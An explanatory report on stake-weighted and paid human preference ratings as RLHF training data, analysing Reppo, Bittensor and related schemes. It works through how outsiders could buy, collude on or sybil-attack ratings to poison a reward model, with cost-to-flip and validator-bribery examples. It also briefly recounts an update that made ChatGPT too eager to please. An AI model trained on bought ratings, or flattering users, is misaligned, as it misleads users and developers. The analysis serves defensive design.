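# Stake-Weighted and Paid Crowd Ratings as AI Training Feedback, and Whether They Can Be Kept from Being Bought

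## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to buy one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. A person reads a question and two answers from a model, then picks the better one. That choice is called a preference rating. Developers collect thousands of these ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to train the first model.

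Usually every rating counts the same, but Reppo and Bittensor, two networks with their own crypto tokens, give more weight to ratings from people who have locked up more of the network's token. Such a deposit is called a stake, and a rating that counts in proportion to it is stake-weighted. This is meant to make people rate carefully, because they have something to lose. But it also turns money into influence, which may make it easy for an outsider to pay for the result. Anyone who builds or judges such a scheme needs to know how someone could buy the result and how much it would cost.

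### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer users' questions. They collect preference ratings and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Then the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the language model the policy in this last step.

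Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one. The winning answer only has to beat the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

The link between ratings and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The probability that a rater picks A is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

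Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded ratings most likely. In practice, they minimise the sum of −log P(winner beats loser) over all ratings. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 60 pick A. If these were the only ratings, the best fit would put A's score ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 points above B's.

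A reward model uses the same parameters for all questions, so a rating on one pair of answers also changes the scores of similar answers that nobody has rated. This makes ratings useful, and it is also why somebody might want to buy them.

During the last step, developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and a coefficient, β, sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, so a policy optimised for the score alone can end up producing high-scoring answers that read badly. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the rated pairs themselves, using the same Bradley-Terry formula.

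### Where a rater's weight enters

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, write the sum in a more general form:

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

Here ℓᵢ is the −log P term for rating i, and wᵢ is a weight of zero or more. Ordinary training sets every weight to one. Driss and colleagues instead tune the weights until the trained model does well on a small, trusted dataset. They tried this on 155,577 votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. The tuned weights cut the loss on unseen science, maths and coding comparisons by 15% relative to equal weights.

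A stake-weighted scheme gives each rating from rater k the weight s(k) divided by the total stake, where s(k) is the amount k has staked. In an equally weighted pool of n people, each person's ratings get the weight 1/n. For a single pair, the fitted lead of A over B becomes ln(weight behind A / weight behind B), so sixty people who stake one token each have the same effect as one person who stakes sixty.

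Weight in this sense means influence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead uses the word for a rating's reliability: the probability w that the recorded label matches the true preference. At w = 1, training accepts the rating as recorded; at w = ½, the rating carries no information; and at w = 0, training treats the opposite label as correct. The paper estimates a separate w for each comparison, while an older method, Crowd-BT, uses one per rater. A stake is visible before anyone has rated anything, but it measures only how much someone has deposited. The designer still has to argue that people with large deposits are also reliable.

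### Sixty to forty

If the 100 raters have equal votes, someone who wants B to win has to get 11 of the people who picked A to switch. Ten switches would leave a tie, and an eleventh would make it 49 to 51 in B's favor.

Now suppose that ratings are weighted by stake and A again leads 60% to 40%, but one of A's backers holds 30% of all the stake. If that holder switches, A loses 30% to 70%. In either pool, a buyer must switch more than half of the lead, which here means more than 10 votes or more than 10% of the stake, and one person can hold that much stake. A buyer can also pay people to abstain, but each abstention reduces the lead by only half as much as a switch. With equal votes, 21 of A's backers would have to abstain. With stake weights, it would still take only the one holder, because A would then trail 30% to 40%.

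The stake-weighted result may still be expensive to buy. The cost to flip, which is the least an outsider must spend to reverse the result of a rating round, depends on each rater's price as well as the number of raters who must be bought. If ordinary raters would switch for $5 each, flipping the equal pool costs $55. The large holder may want thousands, particularly if news of the sale would lower the value of the stake. Buying the large holder is simpler, though, because the buyer has to approach only one person, and only that person might reveal the deal.

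### What people still rate in 2026

Human ratings are now one of several sources of feedback. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers reward the model for passing, without human raters. For other tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference ratings and rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer) as the two dominant kinds of feedback. AI models can provide both preference ratings and rubric marks. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human rating costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI rating costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are much noisier than AI ratings but much less biased.

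Large developers still pay for human ratings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the data it used to train Gemini. Unpaid users also contribute ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which may have been one of several changes that together made the model too eager to please. As Lambert notes, the exact mix of human and AI ratings used to train the leading models is not public, so nobody outside the companies can say how much a given number of bought ratings would affect those models.

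### How money can enter

Developers normally pay a vendor a flat fee for the work, and a rater earns the same for picking A as for picking B. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as a small one. The usual problem with flat fees is careless rating. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater as either fully committed or labelling at random. Random labels move a 60-to-40 split closer to even, but they do not favour any particular seller or party.

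Pay for agreement gives raters a bonus when their reports match those of other raters, since there is no answer key to check them against. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose such a scheme, which is meant to reward both effort and truthfulness, though they present its main properties as something they hope to prove. A crude version can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. A rater who prefers B, and knows how the other 99 raters have split, will match a randomly chosen one 61% of the time by reporting A and 39% of the time by reporting B. The rater therefore has a reason to report A even if nobody has bought that vote. In the same way, a buyer who can make raters expect a majority for B will get some votes for B without paying for them.

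Under stake weighting, a rater deposits money and has extra influence for as long as it stays there, without needing to pay it to anyone else. With tips, a reader sends money to the author of the answer they prefer, and the scheme counts the sum as votes. An author could therefore tip their own answer from a second account and lose only the fees. Schemes can also combine these arrangements, for instance by paying staked raters a curation reward for backing content that others also back.

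### Bought ratings and their neighbours

A bought rating is one that a rater gives because someone paid for that particular verdict, rather than for the work of rating. The definition depends on the rater's reason, which the data do not show. Two reasonable raters may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a bought vote for B looks like a sincere one. Luo and colleagues give a way to measure how hard the two are to tell apart. Suppose there are even odds that someone has reversed a single rating. Even if an investigator knows the true score gap d between the answers, the smallest possible error rate in telling a reversed rating from a sincere one is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). For the 60-to-40 pair, this is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

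Honest paid work can look much like bought ratings. Vendors' raters follow detailed instructions from the developer, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they report the preferences in the instructions or their own. Suppose the instructions tell raters to favour answers that recommend the developer's own products. The fee is the same whichever answer a rater picks, but a rater who ignores the instructions will lose the job. This is still honest paid work, because the developer knowingly ordered these verdicts for its own model. Users might well object, but the developer has not been cheated. If a rival's agent had bribed the vendor to slip in a similar instruction, the ratings would be bought.

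People also rate in their own interest without being paid. A nurse who prefers answers that speak well of nurses is still giving the sincere preference that the rating asks for. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who instead misreport their preferences to steer the model. They prove that, under one existing method of combining raters, a single such person can in the worst case ruin the model for everyone else by exaggerating on a feature that no rater cares about. The result is limited to scores that are linear in known features, and worst cases are not typical, but it does mean that keeping buyers out would not make every rating sincere. An employee of a software firm who favours answers that mention the firm's product is acting in self-interest if they simply like the product, but the rating is bought if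 a manager has made such ratings part of the job, because the salary then pays for it.

Collusion means raters coordinating their ratings for private gain, for example by voting for one another's work. When two contributors agree to exchange votes, it seems more useful to class this as collusion than as a purchase, though either label is fair, because there is no payment to trace and the evidence is in who votes for whom. If the contributor with less stake pays the other tokens to make up the difference, the larger holder's rating is bought as well.

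In a sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to be counted as many people. With equal votes, B's supporter could open 21 new accounts and win 61 to 60 without paying any rater, but splitting a stake among accounts gains nothing when weight is strictly proportional to stake. An attacker can also rent accounts. If eleven real people who picked A pass an identity check and then hand over their logins for a fee, the buyer can change all eleven votes. This is still one person acting through many accounts, but checking identities at sign-up would not catch it. When calculating cost, it counts as buying ratings, because the buyer has to pay eleven account owners.

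### Who would pay

A company that sells accounting software may want a model to recommend its product. A single rating that compares two answers about such software is worth almost nothing to the company. A few hundred ratings that favor its product could be worth a good deal if the reward model extends that preference to questions nobody rated and the trained model then advises many customers. The gain comes late, though, and it is uncertain because the developer may filter out the ratings or outweigh them with data from elsewhere.

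A contributor whom the platform pays by score can work out much more easily what a bribe is worth. Suppose A and B come from two contributors and the winner gets $500. B's author profits if winning takes less than $500 in bribes, which allows about $45 for each of eleven raters or nearly $500 for the one large holder. This contributor is probably the most dependable of the likely buyers, because the prize arrives when the round closes, whether or not anyone ever trains a model on the result.

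Political groups pursue longer-term goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention raters who misreport to strengthen narratives that suit their views, and an organised group could do the same on a larger scale. It may not need to pay, because supporters will often rate for free. Paying becomes useful when few raters support the group, or when a few holders who do not share its cause have most of the weight.

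## Two systems that weight ratings of AI output by stake

Reppo asks people to vote on text, images, video and other material, and offers the results as training data. Bittensor pays people to run AI models and pays others to score the output. Reppo has described itself as "Bittensor for AI training Data", but the two networks have different rules, and many of Bittensor's scores come from programs rather than people.

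### From tokens to votes on Reppo

Caroline Cai and Raghav Ramadya founded Reppo in 2024, and its team has at most ten people, according to .agent community's *Reppo* (2026), a profile in an online directory. The network consists of markets called datanets, each for one kind of data. Anyone can open a datanet, and its owner then decides who may publish, vote and buy there, as Reppo's *Datanets* explains. Reppo describes a round roughly like this:

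1. A publisher pays a fee and submits something, such as an AI-written answer to a medical question.
2. Voters lock REPPO, the network's token, and receive voting power in return. They can spread this power over any datanets that admit them.
3. For 48 hours, voters support or oppose submissions. The weight of a new vote falls in a straight line as the round goes on.
4. The round closes, the network pays out rewards, and the votes become data for training or testing AI models.

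The locking rule is a form of vote escrow, which crypto projects developed for votes on how to run themselves. Curve, a crypto exchange, uses the general form:

voting power = tokens locked × (lock time ÷ maximum lock time)

Curve lets holders lock tokens for up to four years, and 1,000 tokens locked for four years give as much power as 4,000 tokens locked for one. Power depends on the time left in the lock, so it shrinks as the unlocking date approaches.

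Reppo favours long locks more strongly. *veTokenomics for Pods*, an undated Reppo design document, raises the fraction in brackets to a power greater than one. With an exponent of two and a four-year maximum, 4,000 tokens locked for one year would give 250 votes, while 1,000 tokens locked for four years would still give 1,000. The live network may differ, because Reppo warns in the document that it might build fewer features than described.

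Suppose a doctor locks 1,000 tokens for three months and an investor locks 1,000 for four years. Under Curve's formula the investor has 16 times the doctor's power, or 256 times with an exponent of two. The investor has more reason to care what the token will be worth in four years, but a developer can't tell from the length of the lock which of them can spot a wrong dose.

The decline within each round also weights votes by how early they are cast. If a vote's weight falls steadily from full to zero over the 48 hours, a vote cast after 12 hours counts for three quarters and one cast after 36 hours for a quarter. A buyer who waits until hour 36 needs four times as much voting power to have the same effect as at the start. Reppo means this to reward people who recognise good data before others do, but it also reduces the weight of raters who spend a day checking a submission before voting.

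Holders can use their voting power anywhere on the network, so someone who normally votes elsewhere can move all of it into one small datanet for a single round. A modest share of the network's stake may be enough to win there. The main protection is the datanet owner's control over who votes, which works only if the owner uses it.

Reppo's vote totals also have to be converted into comparisons before they can serve as preference ratings, because a voter supports or opposes one submission at a time. If a developer treats 600 votes for one submission and 400 for another as a head-to-head result, the first gets the same fitted lead as if 60 out of 100 people had preferred it. But it may be ahead only because it appeared earlier in the round, when votes counted for more.

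### What Reppo's voters earn and risk

In its early documentation, Reppo asked voters to predict which content would receive the most support. According to an early version of its *Stake-Assured Human Feedback*, half of the new tokens created at the end of each round went to creators who had received votes and half to the voters who had backed them. Reppo's *Incentive Framework* describes the same split, with sealed votes.

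As when raters are paid for agreeing with each other, a voter who prefers B but expects A to win may vote for A. A reward model trained on such votes would partly learn what token holders expect other token holders to like.

How much this matters depends on how the network divides the voters' half. Under Reppo's design document, new tokens are split in proportion to votes, with some adjustments such as a discount for newcomers. Suppose the voters' half is 1,000 tokens, submission A has 600 votes and submission B has 400. A's backers share 600 tokens and B's backers 400, so each vote earns one token either way. This removes the reason to follow the crowd, but a voter also loses nothing by switching to B for a small bribe. If the creators' half is also split by votes, publishers have a reason to vote for their own work, since each vote earns them one token as a voter and another as a creator.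 A rule that paid extra for backing the winner would make switching to a losing submission more costly, but it would bring back the reason to vote with the majority.

Reppo's later description claims less for stake. It says that locked capital is not "a substitute for domain knowledge", and that expertise comes from the owner's choice of task, participants and standards. Stake then decides only how much each admitted voter counts. Reppo also says that rewards depend on how the owner sets up the datanet, but according to its *FAQ*, owners currently adopt a standard reward scheme. The network gives 45% of new tokens to publishers, 45% to voters, 5% to datanet owners and 5% to its own treasury, so publishers and voters still receive equal amounts.

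It is less clear what voters stand to lose. The .agent community profile claims that voters lose capital if they approve poor data. Reppo's own account of a round says that voters risk capital but includes no step at which they would lose it for approving poor data. In the design document, the penalty is for withdrawing early, and a voter who does so halfway through the lock loses a quarter of the deposit. A voter who stays to the end gets the tokens back, however they voted, though the tokens may be worth less by then. DefiLlama, which tracks crypto tokens, showed in August 2026 that REPPO had lost 47% of its price in 30 days. That is a serious risk for anyone with locked tokens, but it is the same for careful and careless voters, and a single bad vote would hardly affect the price.

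### Who uses Reppo's data

There is little public evidence of use. In a paid press release, Chainwire's *Reppo Foundation Secures $20M Capital Commitment to Solve Training Data Bottleneck* (2026), a co-founder reports more than $2 million of trading in a month and says users are using datasets they have collected to fine-tune agents for Polymarket, a betting site, and to detect security vulnerabilities. However, trading volume is not income from data, and the release identifies none of these users. On DEX Screener, another token-tracking site, Reppo says it has more than 90,000 users but not how many vote. The .agent community profile describes subscribers "ranging from robotics startups to frontier labs", without naming any.

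None of these sources names a customer, gives the number of voters or identifies a model trained on the votes. Reppo's *Subnets* announces a plan to publish open datasets meant to show that its data is better than ordinary vendors' data, but it reports no results. Reppo now makes the narrower claim that stake-backed competition can find useful information faster than flat-rate labelling alone, if tasks are well designed and the rules on who takes part are credible. That may be true, but testing it would require having flat-fee raters judge the same submissions and comparing the models trained on each set of ratings.

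According to DefiLlama, Reppo's holders had staked tokens worth about $1.65 million, and all REPPO in circulation was worth about $5.1 million. An outsider who bought another $1.65 million worth and locked it for the average lock period would have roughly as much voting power as everyone else combined. The purchase might cost much more than that, because only about $110,000 worth of REPPO traded per day and a buyer this large would push up the price. Taking over one small datanet would cost far less.

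### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor consists of many markets called subnets, each with its own task, such as answering prompts or storing files. Miners do the task and validators score the results. Other holders of TAO, the network's token, can delegate their stake to a validator and share in its earnings. The network regularly creates new TAO and pays it out according to the scores.

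Bittensor's documentation of its scoring rule, *Yuma Consensus*, says that AI output on this scale "demands automated evaluation". Validators therefore often use a program to score miners' answers, without anyone reading them. The validator's operator still chooses which score to submit, so a buyer can pay the operator to submit a different one. Bittensor is useful evidence on whether stake-weighted scoring can withstand bribery, but it provides little evidence of how well token holders judge answers.

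For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. This benchmark is a kind of stake-weighted median. The network clips any higher score to the benchmark, then multiplies each validator's score by their stake and adds up the results. Miners receive new tokens in proportion to these sums.

Suppose a subnet has two miners, A and B, and three validators. Each validator divides one point between the miners. Validators 1 and 2 score honestly, but B has bribed Validator 3.

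| | Share of stake | Scores for A and B | After clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 40% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 47% |
| Validator 2 | 35% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 41% |
| Validator 3 | 25% | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.4 | 12% |

Validators with 75% of the stake gave A 0.6, so that is A's benchmark. Only Validator 3 gave B more than 0.4, so B's benchmark is 0.4, and the network cuts Validator 3's score for B from 1 to 0.4. The sums are then

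A: 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45

B: 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.40

B receives 0.40/0.85, or 47% of the miners' pay. It would have received 40% if everyone had scored honestly, and 55% with the bought score and no clipping. Clipping therefore removes about half of B's gain. B keeps the rest because the rule lowers high scores but does not raise low ones, so Validator 3's zero for A still counts.

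Bittensor pays validators through bonds. A bond is a validator's share in a miner's success, and it grows with the validator's stake and the score it gave that miner. A setting called the bonds penalty determines whether the network uses the original or the clipped score to calculate bonds. The table assumes the full penalty and, because bonds change gradually, scores that have stayed the same for many rounds.

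Under these assumptions, Validator 3 earns 12% of the validators' pay instead of the 25% it would get for honest scoring, a loss of 13 percentage points. B gains only seven points of the miners' pay. Because the two pools are equal in size, B's extra earnings cannot fund a bribe large enough to cover Validator 3's loss. With no bonds penalty, Validator 3 would lose less than four points and both could profit, so the protection depends on how the penalty is set as well as on clipping.

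If B also bribes Validator 1, the bribed validators have 65% of the stake. If both then give A nothing and B the full point, A's benchmark drops to zero, B's rises to one, and B receives all of the miners' pay. The network clips Validator 2's honest score for A to zero, and Validator 2's share of the validators' pay falls from 35% to 18%. The rule penalises any validator who disagrees with the majority of the stake, even an honest one. Because it rewards agreement, a validator can also collect rewards without judging anything by copying the others' scores, which is called weight copying.

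In *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, Bittensor's original paper on the method, Luus, Steeves and colleagues calculate that honest participants need at least 60% of the stake and 75% of the useful work to keep their share of the stake. They therefore warn that even a minority with 40% of the stake and 25% of the useful work might be able to attack the system.

The defence is harder when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, when all validators on a side gave matching scores, honest participants with 60% of the stake had to supply 60% of the useful work to keep that share. When scores typically varied by 40% of their average, honest participants had to supply 73%, because manipulated scores are easier to hide among scattered ones. This matters for applying the rule to preference ratings, where sincere raters often split 60 to 40.

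### Who held Bittensor's stake

All of these guarantees assume an honest majority of stake, so it matters how many people hold that majority. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets (accounts on the network) in all 64 subnets then active. Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but they used public blockchain data that others can check.

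In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough to make up a majority of the stake, which would be fewer than five wallets in a subnet of 500.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates how concentrated scoring power was, because it includes the wallets of miners, who do not score anyone. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. Lui and Sun also found less concentration in larger and older subnets, which suggests that a new scheme is easiest to capture in its first months.

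One person can own several wallets, in which case even fewer people would have to collude. A validator's stake can also include tokens from many delegators, but this does little to deter a buyer, because the operator decides the scores for all of it. The buyer has to compensate the operator for lost earnings, but can ignore the delegators' losses unless the delegators notice and move their stake. Lui and Sun's main remedy is to cap how much stake can count for any one wallet.

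### Whether better work earned more

Lui and Sun also asked whether Bittensor pays for quality, and concluded that it rewards stake much more. In their data, miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.30 with performance and 0.50 to 0.80 with the miners' own stake. For validators, the correlation between reward and stake was 0.80 to 0.95.

The figures for miners are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure of performance is based on validators' agreement. Lui and Sun use trust, which Bittensor defines as the share of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. In the example with one bribed validator, A's trust is 100% and B's is 0.40/0.55, or 73%. A miner that gets the same very low score from every validator also has a trust of 100%, but earns almost nothing. Trust and pay could therefore be only loosely related even if every validator judged perfectly. To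 find out whether better miners earn more, a researcher would have to test their work independently.

Miners' stake and pay could also be correlated because miners who do well keep their earnings staked. Bittensor's formula for miners' pay includes the validators' stake but not the miner's own. For validators, stake does raise pay directly, as the designers intended. In the example, validators 1 and 2 gave identical scores, and their pay differs only because their stakes differ.

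Lui and Sun's data stop just before the Dynamic TAO upgrade of 13 February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. The upgrade replaced their decision with a valuation based on the stake in each subnet. Lui and Sun expected this to materially change how concentrated stake was, so their percentages may no longer hold in late 2026. The scoring rule has changed less. Bittensor's documentation still describes clipping at a benchmark that normally requires half of the stake. Subnets can now switch on Yuma3, an option that calculates bonds differently, so a bribed validator on a subnet that uses it could lose more or less than in the example.

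## Choosing the weights: when stake helps accuracy and when it hurts

Even if nobody sold ratings, a designer would still have to decide how much each rater should count. If raters make independent mistakes, each rater's weight should depend only on their accuracy. Stake works well when it is close to this ideal weight, and badly when wealth has little to do with accuracy.

### What the best weights would be

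Suppose each rater estimates, on a numerical scale, how much better answer A is than answer B. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. A rater's error variance v is the average squared error. If the weights w add up to one and the errors are independent, the weighted average has an error variance of

w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ

The error of the weighted average is lowest when moving a little weight from one rater to another makes no difference, which happens when weight times error variance, w × v, is the same for everyone. The best weight is therefore proportional to 1/v, which statisticians call the rater's precision, so a rater with half the error variance of another should count twice as much.

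If five equally good raters make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the equally weighted average of their ratings has an error variance of 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one rater holds 60% of the stake and the other four hold 10% each, weighting by stake raises the variance to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. This is only as accurate as 1/0.40 = 2.5 equally weighted raters, so half of the work is wasted.

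The more concentrated the stake, the more accuracy the pool loses. If five of 500 equally good raters split 90% of the stake equally, the pool would be about as accurate as six raters. Stake is about that concentrated among the wallets in Lui and Sun's median Bittensor subnet.

Stake weights can still be more accurate than equal weights if the large holder rates more accurately than the rest. In the pool of five, this happens once the 60% holder's error variance falls below 0.375, which makes that one rating as good as the average of about 2.7 ordinary ones. When that variance is one sixth, the stake weights are optimal and give the pool's average an error variance of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for equal weights.

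When raters choose between A and B and one answer really is better, each rater's weight should depend on their probability p of choosing correctly. If A and B are equally likely beforehand to be the better answer, the best weight is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a recent proof. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by that rater's p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum.

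A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. Even a rater who is right 99% of the time should count only about 11 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time, but stakes can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

Unequal stakes can do more damage in a weighted vote than in an average, because whoever holds more than half of the stake decides every comparison. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer by simple majority 84% of the time. If one of them holds 60% of the stake, the stake-weighted vote is right only 70% of the time. For stake weighting to do as well as a simple majority, the large holder would have to be right about 89% of the time.

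All of this assumes independent errors, which Berend and Kontorovich consider the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule. If the errors of any two raters in the first example are correlated at 0.5, the error variance is 0.60 with equal weights and 0.70 with stake weights. The gap matters less than it does with independent errors, because no set of weights can remove a mistake that everyone shares. People who bought the same token early may well share some mistakes.

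### Voters who correct the weights themselves

Raters who know the weights are bad could adjust their ratings to compensate. Tsoukalas and Falk (2020), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, token holders estimate the unknown quality of a product. They all start from the same expectation, and each receives a private signal, which is the true quality plus a random error. Each holder reports a number, and the platform averages the reports, weighting each by the holder's tokens. The closer the average is to the true quality, the more the tokens are worth, so every holder wants an accurate result.

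A truthful voter reports their own best estimate, while a strategic voter reports whatever number will make the platform's average most accurate. Suppose all five raters start from an estimate of 5 out of 10 but have little confidence in it. The 60% holder has three fifths of the influence but should have one fifth, so they report a number only a third of the way from 5 to their signal, turning a signal of 8 into a report of 6. A 10% holder has half the influence they should have, so they double their signal's distance from 5, turning a signal of 7 into a report of 9. The average is then the same as under equal weights, with an error variance of 0.20.

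Tsoukalas and Falk prove that if all voters are strategic, the platform reaches the best possible accuracy with either token weights or equal weights. But the voters need to know one another's stakes and precision, and to report on a scale that lets them exaggerate. A preference rater who can only pick A or B cannot report a stronger preference. On Reppo, a large holder could use only part of their voting power, but would earn less if rewards depend on votes cast.

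A single truthful voter keeps the platform from its best result, and how much accuracy it loses depends on that voter's stake. If one of the 10% holders is truthful and the other four raters are strategic, the error variance rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. If the 60% holder is truthful, it rises to 0.40 even when the others use their best strategy, because they can't see the large holder's error and so can't offset it.

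When everyone is truthful and equally precise, equal weights are always at least as accurate as token weights, and their advantage grows as holdings become more unequal. When voters differ in precision, either weighting can be more accurate. In Tsoukalas and Falk's example of two voters with error variances of 1 and 2.25, token weighting does better if the more precise voter holds between 50% and about 90% of the tokens. Above that, equal weighting does better because token weighting almost ignores the other voter's information.

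In this example, the error variance averaged over every possible split of the tokens is about 0.15 above the best possible under token weights and 0.10 above it under equal weights. This average assumes that wealth is unrelated to skill, which supporters of stake weighting dispute. However, token weighting's gains over equal weighting tend to be small compared with its losses, so a designer should want evidence that large holders rate better before relying on token weights.

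### Why large holders work harder

Supporters also argue that people with more at stake take more care. Tsoukalas and Falk extend the model to let voters work to improve their signals, and they find that larger holders put in more effort because they own more of the gain. Suppose checking an answer costs $30 of someone's time and adds $1,000 to the total value of all tokens. A holder with 10% of the tokens gains $100 and will check it, while a holder with 1% gains $10 and won't.

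If the platform counted all votes equally, the large holder would have the same reason to work, because the gain comes from owning tokens. A designer could therefore let people hold different numbers of tokens and still give each person one vote. This result assumes strategic voters, who can restore their influence under any weights. A truthful voter whose rating barely counts has less reason to improve it, so in a pool of truthful voters the weights would affect effort.

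Even strategic voters put in less total effort than they would if one planner directed them all, because each holder does all the work of their own checking but receives only part of the benefit. Tsoukalas and Falk also find that when all voters start out equally precise, the platform does best if they hold equal numbers of tokens. When holdings are unequal, the extra work by large holders does not make up for the work small holders skip.

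### A list that unequal stakes get wrong

*A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) analyses Steemit, a blogging site where votes on posts count in proportion to the voter's tokens. The paper scores how much each person likes a post from 0 to 1 and defines the best post as the one with the highest total. Theorem 1 states that if any two voters have different stakes, there is some list of posts on which the best post does not reach the top, even if everyone votes honestly.

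A simplified version of their proof needs only two voters, one with three tokens and one with a single token:

| | Three-token holder's liking | One-token holder's liking | Total liking | Stake-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Post 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |

Post 2 has the higher total, but Post 1 wins the vote.

This worst-case theorem guarantees that a bad list exists, but doesn't show how common such lists are or how much worse the winner is. With stakes of 101 and 100, the same construction produces two posts whose totals differ by only half a percent, so it would matter little if the wrong one won. Kiayias and colleagues also ran simulations, but only with equal stakes, so they don't show how often unequal stakes cause mistakes.

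If one of the five raters holds 60% of the stake and the other four hold 10% each, stake weights and equal weights disagree about which of two posts is better in one case out of four. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that the difference between each rater's opinions of the two posts is drawn independently from the same bell curve.

The theorem also assumes that everyone's liking should count equally. This is reasonable for a site that wants to please its readers. For medical answers, though, a designer may want doctors to count for more, and then the post with the highest total liking is not necessarily the best. Unequal weights may be fine in that case, as long as they reflect medical knowledge.

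### Where money does follow accuracy

The best argument for stake comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and later learn what happened. Some bettors follow the Kelly rule, betting the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when bettors follow this rule, the market's probability for an event is the average of their own probabilities, weighted by wealth.

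Suppose two bettors have $50 each. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and the other 40%, so the market's probability is 60%. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by their own probability divided by the market's. The first ends up with $67 and the second with $33. If they again give the next event 80% and 40% chances, the market's probability will be 67%. If the first event doesn't happen, they end up with $25 and $75, and the market's probability for the next event will be 50%.

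Wealth therefore reflects past accuracy. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by log loss, which adds up −ln of the probability given to each actual outcome. They prove that the market's total loss exceeds any bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the market's total loss is at most 4.6 points higher than the best bettor's, however many events there are. Over 1,000 events, that is less than 0.005 points per event.

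This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. But it requires that wealth move only between the bettors. Someone who brings in a large sum gains influence without having predicted anything, and that influence shrinks only as they lose bets. A token that anyone can buy has the same weakness.

Numerai, a hedge fund that Richard Craib founded in 2015, uses stake in a similar way. Outside participants, and now their AI agents, submit predictions about stocks. The fund combines these into its Meta Model and trades on it. According to Numerai's *Staking*, participants can stake its token, NMR, only on their own predictions, and a prediction with no stake has no weight.

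Numerai scores each round over 60 days. It pays new tokens for a positive score and destroys staked tokens for a negative one. In main-tournament rounds since 6 November 2026, a stake can earn up to 200% or lose up to 100%. This gives participants a much stronger reason to be careful than Reppo's returnable deposit does, because the loss depends on how good the prediction was.

Poor forecasters can still keep their influence for a long time. Suppose one participant has ten times another's stake and loses 10% each cycle, while the other gains 10%, and both reinvest everything. The smaller stake overtakes the larger after 12 cycles. Participants normally spread their stake over 64 overlapping rounds, so each part completes a cycle about every three months, and overtaking takes about three years. In *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath*, a forum discussion of older rules, one participant complained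 that losses shrank the stakes of large, badly performing participants too slowly.

Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that Numerai managed more than $900 million in early December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier, and planned to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. This growth shows that investors trust Numerai with their money, but it is weak evidence about whether stake weighting improves accuracy, because Numerai's FAQ states that the fund does not disclose its performance, and other parts of the business may explain the growth.

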